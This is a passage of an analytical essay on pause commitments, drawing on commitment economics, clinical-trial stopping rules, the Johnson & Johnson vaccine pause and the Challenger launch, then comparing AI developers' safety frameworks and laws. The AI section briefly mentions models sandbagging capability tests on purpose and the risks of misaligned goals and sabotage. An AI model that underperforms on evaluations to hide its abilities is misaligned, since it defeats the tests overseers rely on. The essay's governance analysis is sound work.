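Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, and find that the best rule can be a simple cap on spending. For a developer, the urgency of launching would take the place of the need to spend. A good rule would then leave ordinary decisions to the developer and constrain it most when the claimed benefit is largest, but the trigger in the worked example gives way in exactly that case.

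The comparison is imperfect because a saver can choose any amount, while a launch is closer to all or nothing. The proof also assumes that needs have a known maximum. If there is no maximum and extreme needs are common enough, complete freedom can be the best rule. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI might be almost unlimited could claim that exception, but would have to show that such benefits are reasonably likely, not just possible.

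### What makes a commitment hold

Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could verify a person's need, a contract could specify the right response to each case and remove the temptation. A promise to pause unless the benefit exceeds 750 would be ideal if anyone could measure the benefit. But the developer supplies the estimate, and an estimate of 751 is enough to release it from the promise. A promise to pause if the system fails a particular safety test is cruder, but other people can check whether it failed.

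It also matters who decides whether the condition for pausing has been met, because a developer who stands to gain from the launch is tempted to break the promise. The developer from an earlier example, who keeps 20 percent of the gain and bears 1 percent of the loss, breaks even at a benefit of 37.5 instead of 750. Even at a benefit of 100, launching is worth 15.4 to them and pausing 14.4, so they would break the promise although nothing had changed since they made it. Somebody without a share in the profits should therefore make the decision.

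Another way to hold developers to a promise is to penalize breaking it. At a benefit of 1,000, the developer gains only 20 by launching, so any penalty above 20 would prevent the launch. But this gain grows with the benefit, reaching 340 at a benefit of 5,000. A fixed penalty of *F* raises the break-even benefit only to 750 + 12.5*F*, so the developer would still gain by launching if the benefit were large enough. A penalty of 8 percent of the benefit would work however large the benefit was.

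Penalties don't have to be high enough to stop everyone. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov studied the charges for withdrawing retirement savings early. Many savers pay them, largely because they suddenly need cash. Ambrus and Egorov showed that such charges can be part of the best contract even though they waste money, because they let people with a real need pay to withdraw early. A notice period can also help. A saver who must give a month's notice to leave a pension plan has to decide before the money is available, and a developer could similarly be required to announce any change to a promise months before it took effect.

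The remaining possibility is an escape clause, which releases the promiser under stated conditions. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an outside audit to this kind of problem. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets people choose freely up to a limit and exceed it only if an auditor confirms the need. Auditing everyone is never best. When audits cost more, it can be better to check only claims in the middle range, but the rule-maker must then enforce decisions that look wasteful afterwards. A rule-maker who would fail to enforce them has a time-inconsistency problem too. In that case, the best rule is again a limit with an escape clause, if audits are worth having at all.

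International trade rules follow this pattern. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes them as letting governments set any tariff below an agreed cap but requiring verification to go above it.

The wording of the clause matters a lot. Halac and Yared note that until 2010, Germany could exceed its borrowing limit in response to a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve its use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

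In the worked example, an escape clause is useful only if the gain from launching, 0.08*B* − 60, exceeds the cost of checking the developer's claim. If an audit costs 40, claims of a benefit below 1,250 are not worth checking. In those cases the developer should pause, which forgoes a gain of at most 40.

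## Stopping rules in medicine and spaceflight

A promise to stop is easier to keep when people can measure the condition for stopping and the person checking it has no stake in the benefits. Clinical trials usually come close to this. But officials had only days or hours to decide, and no agreed numerical limit to apply, when they paused a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021 and when they launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

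### How a trial board decides

In many large trials, a data and safety monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is still running. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lectures on trial statistics, describes a board of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. They typically meet once or twice a year to review results that the researchers running the trial do not see. The board then makes a recommendation to the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision but almost always follows the board's advice.

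One of the lectures' examples is a trial of AZT, a drug researchers hoped would stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. They planned to study 636 mothers and infants. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. A board that sees such a result has to judge whether it could be due to chance, while every further month of the trial means more women are given the placebo.

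Researchers usually test whether a difference between groups could be due to chance by calculating a z-score, which is the difference divided by the typical size of its chance variation. If a treatment does nothing, the z-score has a 5 percent chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96, so researchers normally treat a result beyond those limits as significant. But the 5 percent applies to a single look at the data. With two equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3 percent. It rises to 14.2 percent with five looks and 24.8 percent with twenty, and someone who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm.

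Five looks at separate data would give a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. The actual rate is lower because each look includes the patients from earlier ones.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of two equally good treatments in which an early result was misleading. When each group had 143 patients, treatment had succeeded for 45 in one group and 29 in the other, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 4.2 percent of the time. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger, and such a difference would arise by chance 21 percent of the time. A board that stopped the trial at the early result would have recommended a treatment with no advantage.

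### Two ways to set the boundary

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, statisticians raise the z-score needed to stop. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same raised z-score at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 starting with a very high z-score and lowering it as the data accumulate. The table gives both sets of z-scores for a trial with five equally spaced looks.

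| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 2.040 |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look *i* is 4.562/√*i*, which requires the same accumulated difference between the groups at every look. After only a fifth of the patients, the difference must already be as large as the trial would need at the end, which only a treatment with a very large effect could achieve.

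Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but requires stronger evidence at the end of the trial. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 succeeds under the O'Brien-Fleming rule but fails under Pocock's, so a trial using Pocock's needs more patients to detect the same effect. According to the University of Washington lectures, Pocock recommends against his own procedure. The AZT result, a z-score of 4.03 with 57 percent of the planned data, exceeded what either method would require at 60 percent of the data.

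Both boundaries require looks at planned, equal intervals. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction by fixing in advance how much of the 5 percent a board may use by each stage of the trial. The board can then meet when it likes and calculate the boundary from the share of the planned data collected so far.

These boundaries are not binding. Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat them as one piece of information among several, and to set the plan for interim analyses before the trial starts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines when they publish, so readers can check whether the team followed its plan.

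### One trial stopped for harm and one for benefit

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already giving to heart attack survivors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. Researchers enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had suppressed, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In April 1989 the researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the monitoring board's advice. Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

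A Brazilian trial stopped for the opposite reason, because the treatment appeared to work. Doctors at 12 sites gave stroke patients standard care, either alone or with a procedure to remove the clot mechanically. As Ciolino and colleagues describe, the plan allowed the trial to stop at the first interim analysis if the one-sided p-value was below 0.0125. At that analysis, 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, with a reported p-value of 0.004, and the researchers stopped enrolling. They had enrolled 221 patients by then, and the odds ratio for all of them was 2.28.

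In a trial, a large apparent benefit is a reason to stop, because stopping lets everyone have the treatment sooner. Stopping a trial for this reason is like launching early, and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary guards against doing so on weak evidence.

### Why early successes look too good

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it. A treatment's measured effect fluctuates as results come in, and a board is most likely to stop when the fluctuation is upwards. (Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse works the same way.)

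Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modelled on typical real ones, each with a single interim analysis and an O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundary. About 4.7 percent stopped early. In those trials, the median observed reduction in risk was 55 percent, compared with a true median of 39 percent, and the observed benefit was higher than the true benefit in nine out of ten.

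| Simulated trials with a significant benefit | Typical number of deaths or other events | Typical overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size, stopped early | 72 | 14.9 percentage points |
| Typical size, run to the end | 194 | 5.3 points |
| Very large, stopped early | 588 | 2.3 points |

The size of the overstatement depended most on the number of events. Stricter boundaries helped little. Raising the required z-score from 2 to 3 reduced the overstatement only from 15.7 to 14.5 points. Liu and Garrison recommend continuing until at least 250 events have occurred. They also cite a review of 143 real trials that stopped for benefit, in which the median number of events was 66 and at least 28 trials had not raised the threshold for interim looks.

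Their percentages depend on how often new drugs really work, which they estimated from the opinions of eight doctors and pharmacists. More pessimistic assumptions raised the overstatement to about 24 points, while more optimistic ones hardly changed it. Their results also fit a comparison between 91 real trials that stopped early and completed trials of the same questions.

Stopping a trial early for benefit distorts the estimated size of the benefit much more than the conclusion that a benefit exists. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1 percent of the simulated trials that stopped early. The bias also largely disappears when researchers combine all the trials of a treatment, because trials that continue past an interim analysis tend to understate the effect. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites work by Schou and Marschner that found such combined estimates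 to be essentially unbiased. Early stopping is therefore most misleading when a treatment has only one trial, and stopping early for benefit makes further trials less likely.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

The United States authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a pause after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot in the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The pause was discretionary, since no threshold set in advance required it.

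The pause lasted ten days. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reported that by 21 April, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome among about 7.98 million doses. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. Three had died and four were still in intensive care. The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49, and 11.8 for women in their thirties.

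The CDC then compared these cases with the harm from Covid-19 that the vaccine would prevent. The table shows its estimates for a million doses given in the month after the pause.

| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 56 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 661 | 394 | 1 |
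| Men 18–49 | 272 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 760 | 471 | 0 |

The vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks for people over 50, but the balance was much closer for younger women. Three of the first 15 clotting patients had died. At that rate, seven cases would mean about 1.4 deaths, against six deaths prevented. If the four patients in intensive care had also died, the estimate would be 3.3 deaths.

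These estimates compare the vaccine with no vaccine. Most Americans could also get one of two other vaccines. Nobody had reported this combination of a brain clot and low platelets after either of them, so a young woman with a choice had good reason to take one of those. The CDC's committee of outside advisers still wanted to keep the single-dose vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, such as the homeless and the housebound.

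A second model covered the whole population over six months, with the other vaccines still in use. It estimated that resuming for all adults, at half the earlier pace, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 clotting cases. Resuming only for people over 50 would cause two cases but prevent at most 257 deaths. On 23 April the committee voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults, with a new warning about the clotting risk to younger women. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning.

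The same model gives a rough estimate of the deaths caused by the pause. At the earlier pace, about 1.1 million people would have had the vaccine in those ten days. If none of them ever got any vaccine, roughly 60 to 160 more people would die, but most could have had a dose later or a different vaccine, so the true number was probably much smaller. The pause gave the agencies time to find out who was at risk and to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a standard drug for other clots.

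In May 2022 the FDA also revised the decision to resume, limiting the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

### Effects on trust

Many people feared that the pause would frighten Americans away from vaccination. MacNeil and colleagues cite polls in which the share of people willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent on 19 April, while between 56 and 68 percent were willing to take the other vaccines.

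Early polls gave conflicting evidence about how the pause affected willingness to get any Covid-19 vaccine. In one, 40 percent of respondents said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier. In another, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to take any brand.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports two larger internet surveys covering the periods before, during and after the pause. The hesitant share of unvaccinated people rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. The paper concludes that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because willing people leave the unvaccinated group as soon as they get a dose, so the hesitant share of those who remain can rise even if nobody changes their mind. The surveys are therefore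 better evidence against a collapse in trust than for an effect of any precise size.

### The Challenger launch

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

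On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. Thiokol had calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch. After that launch, engineers had found black soot where gas had blown past the first seal. On the evening of the 27th, in a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident uses testimony to reconstruct what followed. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly but could not put a number on the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy,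 who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep NASA from flying until April.

Mulloy was considering the drawbacks of a permanent 53°F rule, but the delay Thiokol had suggested earlier that day was only until noon or the afternoon.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said a management decision was necessary and asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. Four managers made the final decision. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven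 people on board.

### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly described the meeting the same way. The evidence about cold seals was weak, and when evidence is weak, the decision depends on what has to be proved. An inconclusive result delays a launch if the engineers must show that it is safe, but allows it if they must show that it is unsafe.

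No engineer could have met the second standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that all would fail would have been wrong.

The commission's formal finding about the burden of proof concerned Rockwell, which built the orbiter. On launch morning, Rockwell had told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but said NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. It also determined that the ice had not caused the accident. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position on the O-rings at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's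 remarks had made little difference to him.

The officials with authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level of management and did not mention it when he called the shuttle programme's manager that night. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the argument.

### Mistake or misconduct

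NASA also had a formal mechanism for stopping flights. In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring, it placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. The commission concluded that these waivers had compromised safety and that nothing in the system had required senior managers to consider them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident with the theory that managers had knowingly broken the rules. She abandoned it when, after years in the archives, she found that they had followed the rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). At NASA, a constraint meant that an item needed an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

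In Diane Vaughan's account, engineers found unexpected damage after a flight, analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. They took the next successful flight as confirmation of their judgment, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the following one. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves agreed to earlier flights. Budget and schedule pressure made such compromises seem normal, and as reports moved up the hierarchy, thick packets of analysis shrank to two pages and a ten-minute presentation.

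Vaughan also found that, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the conference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This weakens the claim that the engineers were united against the managers. But Boisjoly's testimony that nobody in the room at Thiokol had argued for launching may still be right, since some of the fifteen were elsewhere.

Vaughan's evidence that the waivers followed NASA's rules is strong, but following the rules did not make the flights safe, and she herself describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Her evidence is also compatible with the commission's finding that Thiokol gave way to NASA, its customer. Boisjoly, who had seen the danger and argued against the launch, objected that she made the participants sound like puppets.

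### Who could override the rule

| | Clinical trials | Vaccine pause | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | An outside board advised and the sponsor decided | The CDC and FDA, with advice from an outside committee | Managers at NASA and Thiokol |
| Was the rule numerical? | Yes, with boundaries fixed before the trial | No, although numerical estimates guided the decision to resume | The 53°F limit was, but engineers proposed it only the night before |
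| Could those who wanted the benefit override it? | Formally yes, but sponsors almost always accept the advice | The manufacturer could not, but the agencies also wanted people vaccinated | Yes, by waiving the constraint and by reversing the recommendation |

A numerical rule was neither necessary nor sufficient for a halt. The agencies paused the vaccine without one, and Thiokol's engineers had a specific temperature limit that no one had agreed to be bound by. Trial sponsors could in principle ignore a board, but they would be overriding independent experts' advice to stop.

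On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol had a veto in practice, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice. Four managers whose company depended on NASA's business decided to give up that veto.

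## How AI companies write their pause triggers

AI companies write their own stopping rules and mostly decide for themselves when those rules apply. They publish the rules in safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with safety frameworks.

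A complete pause trigger has seven parts, and a promise to pause can fail at any of them. The parts are a capability threshold, a test to detect it, a required safeguard, a consequence if the safeguard is missing, someone who decides, an escape clause, and a power to amend all of these.

### One threshold, seven parts

The fullest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment. One of its thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The baseline is what those people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. This baseline stays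 fixed, so a model does not become acceptable merely because other AI models already offer the same help.

Anthropic runs full tests on a model when it is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. A model meets this standard if its effective compute has increased fourfold or if six months of improvements after training have accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Researchers then try to get dangerous help from a version without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below the threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

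A model over the threshold needs two sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. The deployment standard requires defences that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security standard requires protection against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security.

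If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that offer the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no interim measure is good enough, it withdraws the model from use or deletes the weights, depending on which standard it has failed to meet. Anthropic predicts in the policy this will rarely be necessary.

When a model still in training becomes as capable as one that needs the security standard, Anthropic writes, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". According to a footnote, training can resume once the security standard is met, even if the deployment standard is not. So the pause guards against theft, but training can continue before Anthropic has an adequate defence against misuse by customers.

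The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Before going ahead, they must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, but the policy does not require either to approve. In a clinical trial, outside experts recommend whether to stop.

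Another footnote allows an exception. If a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangers the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the United States government for regulation.

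Any of these provisions can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version before it takes effect, but the policy sets no minimum notice period.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

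Version 1.0 relied more on numbers. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous, and it had to repeat them at every fourfold increase. If a model narrowly avoided a warning at one test, its effective compute would have grown fourfold by the next, and it would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

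If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. There were then three possibilities:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, but had to update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to the danger level, training had to wait for the safeguards.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

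Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause but removed much of this detail. Anthropic now had to use whatever evidence it had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, rather than run tests specified in advance. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Version 1.0 had also required stronger safeguards for any model that completed half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Under version 2.0, such abilities led only to more testing and faster preparation.

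Some of these changes followed lapses in the first year. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists four, including a round of tests finished three days late, tests that lacked some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area that were not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules.

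The safeguard also became easier to meet. The security standard in version 2.0 did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded any insider who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or may request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the insiders it excluded are the employees in the best position to steal a model.

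The treatment of rivals changed the most. Version 1.0 said that Anthropic must not measure its own risk against that of other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. It allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. The version 2.0 footnote, which version 2.2 kept, applied to any rival developer, required only that the danger be serious, and did not require Anthropic to consult governments first.

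In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that this footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people still thought the pause commitment was binding.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability makes existing kinds of severe harm much easier to cause, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

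OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. It said that it expected to update the text, including its strictest trigger, before any model became Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting had begun, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, which it still described in much the same terms as in 2025.

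OpenAI's escape clause has stricter conditions than Anthropic's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) interpreted this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

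Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no explicit pause. It lists the conditions under which a risk is acceptable for further development or release, but does not say what happens to training if a model fails them. Safeguards on the model's behaviour against dangerous misuse are required only for release outside the company. Security is also required for further development, but Google DeepMind can accept a lower level than it recommends if that level matches the security of similar models elsewhere, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

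| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training" | "halt further development" (Critical), no release (High) | "prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed" |
| Must training stop? | Yes, if security is inadequate | Yes, at the Critical level | Not stated |
| May benefits enter the decision? | Not when applying the rule, but Anthropic weighed them when setting the safeguards | Not listed as a factor, but the chief executive may accept remaining risk | Yes |
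| May rivals' conduct enter? | Yes, if a rival's actions pose a serious risk | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, as part of the ordinary assessment |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, but the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" |

Anthropic's approach to benefits is closest to the precommitment described earlier. Anthropic weighed the benefits in advance, so a larger estimate of them could be a reason to amend the policy, but not to skip a pause the policy required. Google DeepMind's framework makes benefits part of the decision itself. It calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For cyberattacks, it advises against stronger security partly because that would hinder innovation.

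OpenAI's safety advisers have little formal power to stop a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but under the company's framework it cannot "filibuster", and company leaders may decide without it. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section of DeepMind's framework "thin" and finds that DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

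### Vague thresholds and inconclusive tests

Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on the word "significantly", and OpenAI's equivalent depends on "meaningful" assistance to a novice. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more precise list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government safety institutes but not with the public. Keeping the list private is sensible because it could guide an attacker, but the public then can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

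Requirements for safeguards can be just as vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, objects that OpenAI does not say how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is largely right, because the framework lists many ways to test a safeguard but lets OpenAI judge when the risk is small enough.

Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. When a model fails a test, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may have performed badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

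When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. Anthropic's rule was to treat a threshold as crossed when in doubt. OpenAI's framework calls for a judgment on all the evidence, although the company says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Astra shows that such doubts can be justified. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm that capability.

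Anthropic's rule became harder to apply in February 2026. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If Anthropic had been unable to rule it out, the company would have had to act as if the model had crossed it and explain how it had made the risks of misaligned goals acceptable. To avoid relying on its judgment alone, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold.

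### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Vagueness matters more when the people making the judgment would lose by declaring a threshold crossed. Take the earlier example of a system worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, with a pause that reveals the truth but reduces the benefit by a tenth. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. For society, pausing costs 10 if the system is safe and saves 300 if it is dangerous, so it is better to pause if

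*300 × p > 10 × (1 − p)*, or *p* above about 3 percent

The developer described earlier, who keeps 20 percent of the gain and bears 1 percent of the loss, gives up 2 by pausing a safe system and saves 3 by pausing a dangerous one. For this developer, pausing is better if

*3 × p > 2 × (1 − p)*, or *p* above 40 percent

If the probability of danger is between 3 and 40 percent, declaring the threshold crossed makes society better off and the developer worse off. If the threshold is vague, the developer can avoid declaring it crossed without lying, by resolving each doubtful question in its own favour.

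Anthropic has described this incentive itself. According to Williams and Freund, it said that one reason for version 3.0 of its policy was that the old version discouraged it from declaring thresholds that would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic was justifying a weaker commitment, so it had a reason to stress the old one's defects. But it was also conceding that its past assessments were open to this pressure, which a company would not admit lightly. Williams and Freund see a similar problem in the escape clause, which would reward Anthropic for arguing that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot.

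Companies sometimes act against the incentive. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place, which took a great deal of effort, and OpenAI declared Astra to be Critical. But these cases can't show how often a company has looked at doubtful evidence and decided that a threshold was still some way off.

Version 2.2 gave the decision only to people with a stake in the launch. It provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report on time without checking whether its conclusion was correct.

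### What the law adds

Williams and Freund say the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act drew on these frameworks. None of the three laws requires a pause when a model reaches a particular capability.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks of large-scale harm to be acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. The code can therefore require a pause, but the signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself. (The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is separate, and does not depend on the developer's own verdict.)

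SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it does not require a pause. A developer that promises in its framework to pause and then breaks that promise can be fined up to $1 million. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. As in the earlier example of a fixed penalty, the fine deters a developer less as the expected benefit of a launch grows.

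The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require a pause. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California law and the EU code. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented".

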